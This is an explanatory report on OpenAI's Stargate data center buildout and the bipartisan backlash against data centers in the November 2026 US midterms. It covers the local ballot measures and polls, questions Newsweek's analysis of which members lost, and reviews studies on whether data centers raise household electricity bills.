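# OpenAI and the Democratic backlash over data center expansion, November 2026

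## OpenAI's data centers and the events of November 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is behind some of the largest data centers under way in the United States. A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers, and the ones at issue here mainly train and run AI models. They need so much electricity that they became an election issue in 2026. The common complaint, according to Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, was the household electric bill. Four events that November set the terms of the dispute:

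- On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress after what Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, described as a campaign for curbs on data center construction.
- On 5 November, OpenAI published a "National Community Compact", a set of promises to the places that host its sites. It announced the compact, along with proposals for new laws, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*.
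- On 6 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would go on building, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026).
- On 17 November, current and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, meaning a temporary legal halt, on new AI data centers, as News From The States reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026). Their bill would stop construction until Congress sets federal rules for AI, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026).

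The compact, which appeared two days after the vote, was probably only partly a direct reply to the voters. OpenAI told Fortune that it had worked on the document for months and that it mostly put existing pledges in writing, Gioino reported. Its central pledge, to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades that OpenAI's sites require, dates from January. But Reuters called the launch a charm offensive and linked it to fears that the new Congress could slow the industry. Investors shared those fears, and the US stock market lost about $2.5 trillion on the day the compact appeared.

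Little of this pressure was specific to OpenAI. The moratorium bill would halt new data centers regardless of who builds them, including those planned by the hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large data centers). OpenAI stands out because it plans to add so much capacity and has not yet built most of it.

### Why OpenAI wants so much computing capacity

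AI companies need computing power, which they call "compute", both to train models and to run them. Training a new model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes compute each time someone uses it, so demand grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. OpenAI does both at its site in Abilene, Texas, where it trained GPT-5.5.

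OpenAI gives its fullest account of its reasons for building data centers in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026. The company argues that more compute makes better models, which attract more use, and that the resulting revenue pays for more compute. It also argues that the countries and companies able to build compute will shape the future of AI.

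In *Stargate Community* (2026), a January statement on its dealings with host towns, OpenAI said that more efficient models had increased its need for data centers, because people found more uses for the models as they became cheaper to run, and total demand rose. Growth figures are consistent with that account. Friar said in November that OpenAI's business had grown 70% from the second quarter to the third and that demand from businesses had doubled, Reuters reported. These are the company's own figures, however, and Friar was raising money when she gave them. The loop is most vulnerable at the revenue step, because OpenAI is signing leases that last as long as twenty years, and nobody can forecast demand for AI nearly that far ahead.

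### Stargate and the 10 GW goal

Stargate is OpenAI's program to secure data center capacity with partners, chiefly the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 as a $500 billion effort to secure 10 gigawatts (GW) of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw because power is often harder to get than land or buildings.

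By September 2025 the planned sites totaled nearly 7 GW, according to Fortune (2025). On 29 April 2026 OpenAI said it had already passed 10 GW, having added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days.

The milestone counts "secured" capacity, meaning capacity that OpenAI has arranged to get, and construction may not have started on much of it. Less capacity is under construction, and even less is running. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, surveyed Stargate's seven US sites in the month OpenAI declared its 10 GW goal met. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put their combined planned capacity at over 9 GW. It found activity at all seven, though work at several was still on foundations. Only Abilene was running, at about 0.3 GW, roughly 3% of the goal.

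Abilene has grown since. On 10 September an Oracle executive said that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November, counts all eight as running, for 824 MW. It inferred the status of the last two from satellite images taken in March, when building 8 looked about as far along as building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 then took about seven more months. The 618 MW is firm and the remaining 206 MW is likely, but Epoch AI has counted capacity at this site too early before. In April it had to halve its first estimate after Oracle disclosed a lower number.

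Even at 824 MW, Abilene would not be the largest AI data center in operation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks it third, behind the site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and xAI's Colossus 2.

Companies do not always make clear whether a power figure covers only a data center's computers or the whole site. The 824 MW figure for Abilene is IT capacity, the power available to the computers alone. The grid has to handle the whole site's peak demand, which also includes cooling and other equipment. For companies other than the hyperscalers, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT capacity by 1.4 to get this peak, which for Abilene gives 824 × 1.4 ≈ 1,150 MW, or about 1.2 GW.

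The April survey omits two of OpenAI's biggest projects. One is a campus in Georgia, which Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, put at 3.2 GW. The other is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to take about 8 GW of IT capacity. The table below lists total facility power for the first seven sites, and the stages are as of April 2026 except at Abilene.

| Site | Companies involved | Planned size | Stage |
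|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, Oracle | 1.2 GW | Running; last two of eight buildings probably since about November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage, Oracle | 2.0 GW | Under construction; roofing of first building under way |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Under construction; frame and roofing of first building visible |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure, Oracle | 2.2 GW | Foundation work |
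| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared |
| Georgia | OpenAI | 3.2 GW | Plans public since July 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, Nvidia | About 8 GW (IT capacity) | Agreement signed; first 0.8 GW expected in 2028 |

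The Pike County project is by far the largest. If the 1.4 ratio holds there, its 8 GW of IT capacity means about 11 GW in total, roughly the peak summer demand that New York's grid operator forecasts for New York City. It is also the least certain of the large projects. OpenAI says development depends on permits, environmental reviews, financing and unbuilt infrastructure, including new power plants and transmission lines, and it expects the buildout to run until 2032.

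The table also leaves out capacity that OpenAI gets from Microsoft, which is building a campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.

### A gigawatt in household terms

Fortune equated 600 MW with the electricity demand of roughly 450,000 to 600,000 homes. That works out at between 1 and 1.33 kilowatts for each home, averaged over the day and the year. One gigawatt is 1,000,000 kilowatts, so:

- at 1.33 kilowatts per home, 1 GW matches about 750,000 homes;
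- at 1 kilowatt per home, it matches 1 million homes.

The 10 GW goal would therefore match the power use of 7.5 to 10 million homes. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI, which is less than the Abilene campus would draw with every building at full load.

The comparison is rough, partly because a data center does not always run at full capacity. For a utility, the more important difference is that a gigawatt campus adds its demand within a few years at one point on the grid, often in a rural county, while a million homes are built over decades across a region that already has wires and power plants to serve them. Somebody has to pay for the lines and plants the campus needs, and the debt on them remains even if the campus closes early or never opens.

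### Partners build and own, OpenAI leases

OpenAI does not own most of the sites in the table. Usually, a developer finds the land, puts up the buildings and arranges the power. A second company, often Oracle, buys and installs the chips, and OpenAI uses the data center as a customer. At Abilene, Crusoe is the developer and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the whole site at $31 billion. Most of that never had to appear as OpenAI's own spending.

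SoftBank's sites work a little differently because its subsidiary SB Energy does more of the job itself. In Milam County, SB Energy builds and operates the data center. Oladimeji (2026), in *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center*, reported that OpenAI and SoftBank were each investing $500 million in SB Energy.

The Pike County project has the most detailed public terms. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying only when capacity is finished and ready to lease, and says the money will come from its revenue and from investors. The chipmaker Nvidia, whose products the data center will use, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and giving financial support for the land, power and building shells of the first 4.25 GW. SB Energy and its financiers therefore bear most of the construction risk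 until the first buildings open.

For OpenAI, the attraction is speed and flexibility, and it has already used that flexibility once. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW in favor of other locations, and that Microsoft then took up the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe. A town in that position still gets the data center, but with a different tenant from the one it had heard about.

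Split ownership of the data centers makes it harder for a host community to know which company is responsible for keeping a promise. The November compact's pledge to pay for power and grid infrastructure covers the campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", as Gioino described it. Read literally, that excludes Abilene and Pike County, where other companies own the buildings. OpenAI has made separate promises at some partner-built sites, but the partner often has to carry them out.

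### Who decides whether a project goes ahead

Data centers need approval from more than one authority, and the first decision is usually local. A city, county or township controls zoning, which determines what an owner may build on a piece of land. Its board or council can refuse a change of use or attach conditions such as noise limits. It can also ban later projects. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the Stargate sites, has banned future data centers. In some states, residents can put such limits on the ballot themselves.

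Power is the second hurdle. The local utility has to agree to supply the site, and the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across many utilities, has to confirm that the network can carry the load. State regulators, usually called public utility or public service commissions, oversee what the utility charges. For the Port Washington site, the utility WEC Energy Group proposed a dedicated electricity rate meant to keep the cost of new equipment off other customers' bills. A commission's ruling on such a rate can matter more to ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay regulated prices, than any zoning board decision.

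Developers can avoid part of this by generating power on site. At least three of the seven Stargate sites in Epoch AI's survey will use their own natural gas plants, which spares developers the long wait for a grid connection. They still need emissions permits for the plants.

Governors and legislatures have authority over the regulators and can intervene. In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid connections for data centers, Gioino reported.

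The federal government has mostly played a minor role. It regulates wholesale electricity markets and interstate transmission, but it does not issue a general license for data centers. It is more directly involved in Pike County, where the Department of Energy controls part of the site, on land at a former uranium enrichment plant. A national moratorium would be a much larger federal intervention because it would also bind counties that want data centers.

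## The midterm elections and the votes on data centers

The House Democrats who want a national moratorium will be part of an unusually large majority when the new Congress meets in January. Their party won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, a net gain of 45 or more. PBS News reported in *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) that 258 seats already made the majority the largest since 1992. The 260 include Minnesota's 1st district, where the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount. Runoffs on 12 December will settle the last two seats, both in Louisiana (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

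In the Senate, Democrats took nine seats from Republicans and will hold 54. Two independents caucus with them, for a 56–44 majority. Some articles from the first day or two after the vote give lower totals because several races were still undecided. Neither chamber's majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump.

Democratic House candidates won 56.3% of the national vote and Republicans 42.1%. Democrats had trailed by 2.6 points two years earlier, so the margin moved by almost 17 points. A swing that large would have unseated many Republicans regardless of their position on data centers, so a Democratic win in a particular race is not enough to show that data centers decided it.

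TV ads that featured data centers accounted for hundreds of millions of dollars in spending, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom her ads called "Data Center Darline". Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. However, few voters had a data center rule on their own ballot, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

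### The 41 local measures

Where voters did get a direct say, they were close to unanimous. Ten states had 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November, and voters sided against the industry in 40 of them, Gioino (2026), in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, reported. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. They varied a good deal in how much they restrict, as these examples from Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, show:

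- Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers outright. So did Granville, Hubbard, Urbana and Upper Sandusky.
- Conneaut, Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, as did Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in the same state.
- A Wisconsin city now requires voter approval for development costing more than $450 million.
- A Nevada community refused to allow data centers in an area called the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.

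A 25 MW limit allows a small data center but not one on the scale OpenAI needs. The computers at Abilene alone can draw 824 MW. Some of the Illinois ballot questions and the one in New Jersey were advisory, so local officials can ignore the results.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers. Because the requirements were not specific to data centers, the result does not clearly show support for the industry.

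The tally of 40 combines "yes" votes for bans with "no" votes on proposals to allow data centers. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the measures, sorted them the same way, into "restrict" and "allow". Combining the votes could mislead if people were voting "no" on whatever they were unsure about. In Ohio, though, restricting data centers required a "yes" vote, and voters still chose to restrict them.

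Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, added up 265,967 votes on local measures and found 77% in favor of some restriction on data centers, a lead of 54 points. They write for More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet. The 77% is best read as approximate, because eight of the 47 measures they counted were unfinished on 10 November and they gave two different numbers for how many had passed. But the lead is far too large for a few miscounted towns to explain.

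The measures cannot show how the country as a whole would vote on data centers. The votes that Slade and colleagues counted come to about one for every 450 cast in House races, and the places that voted were not a random sample. Residents or councils usually put a measure on the ballot because a developer has already proposed a data center there. In the Wisconsin city, Janesville, the council had been considering an $8 billion, 800 MW data center campus on the site of a former General Motors plant, according to Ballotpedia (2026). The measure's supporters called themselves No Janesville Data Center. A town with no such proposal had little reason to hold a vote, and its residents might have been less hostile or might not have cared.

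The November results continued a pattern from earlier in the year. Voters had decided four local measures on data centers by 11 August, and a majority favored tighter limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

### What the polls asked

Gallup polled Americans generally in March 2026, which avoids the problem of self-selected towns. Gioino reported that 71% opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. The nuclear figure is a useful baseline because many people object to any large project near their homes. According to Slade and colleagues, 72% of respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns.

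Gallup's 71% is not far below the 77% in the local votes, which suggests that the towns with measures were less unusual than one might expect. The comparison is loose, since someone can dislike having a data center nearby and still oppose a legal ban. Gallup also asked only about people's own area, so a respondent could have said "no" and still been happy for OpenAI to build in the next state. But Gallup conducted the poll before most of the campaign, so the autumn's advertising cannot have created the opposition it found.

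The NBC News exit poll is more directly about the election but harder to interpret. In it, 56% of respondents rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to *OpenAI Hears Voters' Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore described them as 56% of Americans, but an exit poll covers only voters, and many adults did not vote.

The question combined AI and data centers, so someone worried about losing a job to AI counts the same as someone worried about a substation behind the house. A voter can also have several major factors, so a "major factor" is not necessarily the deciding one, and most of the people who cared about electricity bills presumably cared about other prices too. The figure does not show how many people would have voted differently if no candidate had mentioned data centers. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centers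 may sincerely call them a major factor and still have been certain to vote Democratic.

The exit poll is decent evidence that voters were thinking about the subject, but weak evidence of how many changed their vote because of it.

### Did supporting data centers cost members their seats?

Newsweek tried to answer this with a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five policy areas, including data centers and energy. The ratings drew on votes, bill sponsorships and public statements, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary from 30 September. Newsweek had therefore settled its method before anyone knew who would lose, which is a strength.

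The day after the election, Newsweek looked up the losers' scores. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost, 13 (87%) were boosters. Newsweek concluded that the members who most favored accelerating data centers were the most likely to lose. Edwards (2026) repeated that conclusion a week later in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*.

The conclusion does not follow, because the 87% is the share of losers who were boosters. To show that boosters were more likely to lose, Newsweek needed to compare the share of boosters who lost with the share of skeptics who lost, but it did not.

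The gap matters because most House Republicans were probably already boosters. In Newsweek's own ratings on data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats averaged 1.97. Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, noted that 215 House Republicans had voted for a budget bill that would have blocked state and local AI laws. A vote on such a large bill is a crude measure of opinion on data centers, but it shows how little House Republicans differed from one another.

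If, for example, 80% of House Republicans were boosters and their views had no effect on who lost, a random draw of 15 would contain 13 or more boosters about 40% of the time, so Newsweek's result would be unremarkable. If the share were 70%, the chance would fall to about 13%, which is more interesting but still far from persuasive.

Party affiliation complicates the comparison for the same reason. Democrats gained seats across the country, so the members who lost were overwhelmingly Republicans, and Republicans were friendlier to data centers. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* separately sorted 256 members by their statements and other records, and also found a strikingly partisan split. Almost any position held mostly by Republicans would therefore have looked politically risky on 4 November.

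The Senate half of the analysis is not usable. Newsweek wrote that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. It seems to have reached 60% by also counting Graham, whom it included because of her donations from the AI industry. One of the two with booster scores, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

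The other was Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost to Sherrod Brown. He scored only 3.2, close to the middle of the scale, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He had also sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power infrastructure their data centers need. Roger Marshall of Kansas fits the theory even less well. He lost despite scoring 2.3 and saying in July that he would support local moratoriums.

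In a 17-point swing, the Republicans most likely to lose are those who won narrowly last time, and many of them had data centers coming to their districts. A POLITICO analysis, republished in *The Data Center Boom Is Colliding With the Midterms* (2026), found data centers planned or under construction in 40 of 69 competitive House districts, most of them held by Republicans. A Republican who lost in one of those 40 districts may have lost because of the data center or because the district was competitive.

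A better test would compare districts that were equally Republican in 2024 to see whether those with a data center fight swung further than those without one. It would also compare data center boosters with skeptics in similar seats, and use the complete results. Newsweek's 15 losers were an early batch. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina, for example, was not confirmed to have lost until 22 November.

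The same test would help assess the claim in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) that a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district points to the role of data centers. Aronoff may be right about that district, but surprise Democratic wins were common this year, including in places where the local argument was about something else.

Data centers almost certainly did not decide who controls the House, where Democrats had 42 seats more than the 218 they needed. Even if all 13 of Newsweek's boosters lost their seats because of data centers, Democrats would still have won the chamber without those 13. In the Senate, a small effect could have changed the result of individual races, since the Democrats in Alaska and Iowa won with less than 51% of the vote. Losing both would have left the party and its allies with 54 seats.

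Data centers most likely served as a vivid example of a broader complaint about prices. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption", and described builders collecting tax breaks while voters' electric bills rose. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that data centers were "a physical manifestation" of what people distrust about big technology companies. If voters did see data centers as part of a broader complaint about prices, there may be no good way to separate the votes they moved from those moved by the cost of living.

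### Local races with fewer other explanations

The effect is clearer in small contests over a particular project. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats for supporting a $6 billion data center, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). Two council members in Independence, Missouri, lost their seats after backing a tax break for another data center. Later in the year, nearly 70% of Independence voters recalled a third member who had supported the incentives, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*.

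Edgecombe County, North Carolina, is the clearest case. When its commissioners approved a data center near the home of David Batts, a Vietnam War veteran, he told them, "We will primary you." In March he unseated a four-term incumbent. It was a Democratic primary, so neither party affiliation nor the national swing against Republicans can explain the result, though other things may have hurt the incumbent. Still, these races are better evidence than Newsweek's that supporting a data center can end a political career, at least when voters can see the site and know who approved it.

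### How much of the opposition was Republican

The 71% of people who told Gallup they opposed a data center in their area cannot all be Democrats. If half the respondents leaned Republican, and all of the 29% who did not express opposition were among them, about two in five Republicans would still have opposed one. This is the minimum under that assumption, and the true figure is very likely higher. The local measures also suggest that opposition extends beyond Democrats, since the 77% vote for restriction was about 20 points above the Democrats' share of the national House vote.

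Well before November, Kerwin Olson, who runs an Indiana consumer group that wants a state moratorium, told Inside Climate News (*A New Unifying Issue*) that "the MAGA crowd and the Bernie bros" had come to the same view of data centers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that worries about electricity rates, water and jobs cut across party lines, and that candidates in both parties were running ads against data centers.

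Republican officials mostly turned against data centers later than their voters did. By August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). A Washington Post analysis of 4,300 posts and newsletters from politicians, described by Atmos, found that Republican messages about data centers had become sharply negative. Also in August, Greg Abbott paused grid connections in Texas.

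Republicans were divided on data centers. Trump wrote in August that communities should only refuse them if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, said the state did not need a yearlong moratorium. But Trump said he would have signed Husted's bill to make data centers pay for their own power infrastructure.

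After the election, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went further than most Democrats had. He urged his colleagues to pass a moratorium on data centers in the six weeks before they lost their majority, Newsweek reported. Hawley had criticized the industry for years, and few Republican senators have gone as far. Still, a company waiting for the next Republican majority can't assume it would be friendlier.

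## Who pays for the electricity and water data centers use

Voters in both parties blamed data centers for their electric bills. A data center can raise bills even for people whose utility does not serve it. A household's bill covers the power ("supply"), the wires that carry it ("delivery"), and taxes. The Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told McCullough (2026, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*) that supply makes up about 30% to 50% of the total. A large new user can raise both supply and delivery costs, or lower them if the grid has spare capacity.

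### Higher wholesale prices

In much of the country, utilities buy power on a wholesale market. The grid operator calls on power plants from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand, and the last plant it needs sets the price for everyone. A data center runs day and night, so the operator has to call on expensive plants more often.

A data center that raises the price of electricity slightly can cost other customers a lot in total. Suppose a region uses 50 GW at $40 per megawatt-hour, and a new 1 GW data center raises the price to $41. The data center pays $41,000 an hour for its power, while the other customers together pay $50,000 an hour more than before for the same power.

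Electricity prices also vary by place. When the power lines into an area are full, the grid operator has to run more expensive plants nearby, which raises the price there above the price elsewhere. Grid operators therefore calculate prices at many points, called nodes.

A 2025 Bloomberg analysis of tens of thousands of locations found that wholesale electricity prices at some nodes near data centers rose by as much as 267% between April 2020 and April 2025, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts presented this as a rise in people's electric bills, a claim McCullough rated "Mostly False". Even if a utility had bought all its power at the node with the steepest price rise and passed on the whole increase, bills would have gone up by about 80% to 134%, because supply is only part of the bill.

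Starting in April 2020 also makes the increase look larger, because pandemic lockdowns had cut demand and natural gas was unusually cheap. A high price near a data center does not prove that the data center caused it. Average residential prices rose 74% in Maryland between March 2021 and March 2026, probably in large part because of data centers in the region. But prices rose 73% in Maine, which has few data centers.

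*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the Texas grid with and without new data centers to isolate their effect on costs. The model places 371 announced projects, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030, at their reported locations and calculates the cheapest way to expand the grid to serve them. In the main case, which uses 2023 weather, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%.

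The result depends heavily on where new power plants can go. When the model allowed gas plants next to the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. The increase also varied with the weather, from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five weather years.

Many announced projects will never open, so 38.9 GW is probably too high. But even a quarter of the announced load produced a wholesale effect of 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it. In the model, developers build whatever the grid needs by 2030, while real developers wait years for permits and turbines. Those delays would push prices above these estimates.

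### Paying power plants to be available

Some grid operators also pay power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM Interconnection, which serves about 67 million people from Illinois to Virginia, including Ohio, buys these promises at auction. It forecasts demand, accepts the cheapest offers that cover it, and pays every successful plant the same price. A higher forecast therefore raises payments even to plants that have been running for decades.

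PJM's July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, reached the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day and still fell 6.8 GW short, according to *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* (Lichtenberg, 2026). PJM calculated that the price would have been about $555 without the cap.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38.2%, to data centers. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates this by calculating what capacity would have cost without data center demand. Over the last four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46.2% of the total.

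Split evenly among PJM's 67 million people, $6.3 billion is about $94 each for the year. Households will pay less because businesses and data centers cover part of the cost. Customers are getting very little new supply in return. Only 525 MW of new generation cleared the auction, Lichtenberg reported, less than the computers at Abilene can draw.

Data centers accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale electricity price in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The figure includes only capacity payments, not any effect on energy prices or transmission.

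The monitor's estimates are the strongest evidence that data centers are raising costs now, at least in this region. But they rely on PJM's demand forecast, and if that forecast is too high, part of the cost comes from that error.

### Lines and substations charged to everyone

Power lines have no market price, so a regulated utility's rates are based on its costs. They cover what it spends on lines and substations, and in some states on power plants, plus a return that the state commission allows. The commission divides the total among classes of customers, such as households and heavy industry. If it treats a new substation as a shared cost, every class pays part of that cost.

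The formula for dividing shared costs strongly affects what households pay. Many commissions charge each customer class by its share of demand during the few hours when the whole system peaks. A data center that can predict those hours and cut its use may avoid most of the charge, as cryptocurrency miners in Texas have done, according to the University of Florida. In the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues, excluding data centers from transmission cost-sharing raised the household increase from 1.64 to 1.87 cents.

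Tomich (2025) reported in *Utility customers already subsidizing data center boom* that Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative examined 40 regulatory proceedings and found that consumers were already paying for infrastructure built for the technology industry. A review of cases can show how costs move from one group to another, but not how large the total is.

Cornell researchers estimated that data center operators pay about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth, Gioino reported. Lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the burden, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). Cornell's 38% is unrelated to the market monitor's 38.2%, which is the share of capacity costs that data centers cause.

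Cornell's figure depends on which costs count as "linked" to data centers. A new transmission line may serve a data center and also replace an old line the region needed to rebuild anyway. In that case, other customers should pay for some of it. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) says the household share is hard to determine partly because nobody knows exactly how much households benefit from the upgrades.

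In Oregon, large industrial users paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and households paid 20, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections*. This gap does not prove a subsidy, though people sometimes cite such gaps as proof. A large data center costs less to serve per kilowatt-hour because it takes its power at high voltage and does not use the neighborhood lines and transformers that households need. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) places the risk of cost shifting in the transmission lines and power plants that both groups share. Whether the Oregon gap is fair depends on how the state divided those shared costs.

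### Paying for demand that never arrives

Utilities have to start building years before a data center opens. If the developer cancels or the tenant leaves early, either the utility's shareholders or its other customers have to cover the remaining debt.

The risk is real because plans change often. Developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026). Some had probably also applied to several utilities for a single project, which makes demand look larger than it is.

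PJM's customers are already committed to paying for data centers that don't exist yet. The market monitor tied $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that developers had not built but that could be running by the 2027–28 delivery year, Utility Dive reported. Customers will have paid for unneeded capacity if those data centers don't open, but PJM will need all of it and more if they do. PJM expects its peak summer demand to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator.

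### How a data center can lower bills

Much of what a utility spends does not depend on how much power it sells. A power line costs about the same whether it carries half its capacity or nearly all of it. When the grid can already handle a new data center, the same fixed costs are spread over more sales.

Take an invented utility with $500 million a year in fixed costs and sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Its customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A data center then buys another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours and pays the same rate:

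- If the utility needs no new equipment, the charge falls to 4 cents.
- If new equipment adds $125 million a year, the charge stays at 5 cents.
- If it adds $250 million a year, the charge rises to 6 cents.

So the same data center can help or hurt other customers, depending on how much spare capacity the utility had.

Growth in electricity demand seems to have helped keep retail prices down for most of the past decade. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, compared states and found that average retail prices tended to fall where demand grew and rise where it shrank. Having many data centers did not appear to change this pattern, according to a conference presentation of the work, ESIG's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026). New supply was fairly cheap in those years, and most of the growth in costs came from transmission and distribution. *Retail Electricity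 Prices* warned that the pattern may not continue and gave PJM as the example.

The laboratory's finding is a correlation. Developers may choose states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, which would make data centers look harmless. Developers also want quick connections, and the utilities that provide them may spend more on their networks, which could make data centers look more harmful than they are.

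EPRI, a research group that Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates* described as utility-owned, tried to avoid this problem. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) uses instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that influences where data centers are built but doesn't otherwise affect electricity prices. It estimates that each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160% from 2019 to 2024, and EPRI concluded that this growth had cut rates by 6%.

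The 6% seems to come from adding up sixteen 0.4% steps (16 × 0.4% = 6.4%). If each 10% step compounds, ten steps give the same 160% growth and a fall of about 4% instead of 6%. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026), a brief on the work, also reports no evidence that costs shifted onto households.

### Why the studies disagree

Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, also looked for a causal effect and found one in the opposite direction. They linked data center openings from 2010 to 2024 to individual utilities' prices and investments, and found that an opening raised residential rates by 2.1%, or about $3 on a $150 monthly bill. Average rates across all customers rose 2.7%, and the effect was larger at investor-owned utilities and in states with competitive power markets. It was smaller where the utility made better use of its existing equipment,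 as the theory of spreading fixed costs would predict.

Their result and EPRI's cannot both hold for the average customer over the same years, but the two studies measured somewhat different things. EPRI measured statewide growth in capacity over five years, while Meeks and colleagues measured the arrival of data centers at particular utilities over fifteen. A new data center may force a utility to build immediately, while the benefit of extra sales comes later and reaches customers elsewhere in the state. That might explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

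A third study, by researchers writing for the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), found no robust effect. It matched 2,277 data centers in 24 states with what households in each ZIP code told the Census Bureau they paid for electricity from 2014 to 2024. This design would probably miss the most important ways data centers could raise bills. If a utility spreads the cost of a substation over all its customers, people next to the data center pay no more than people fifty miles away, so comparing the two would not reveal the added cost. The comparison would also miss a capacity price that rises across 13 states at once.

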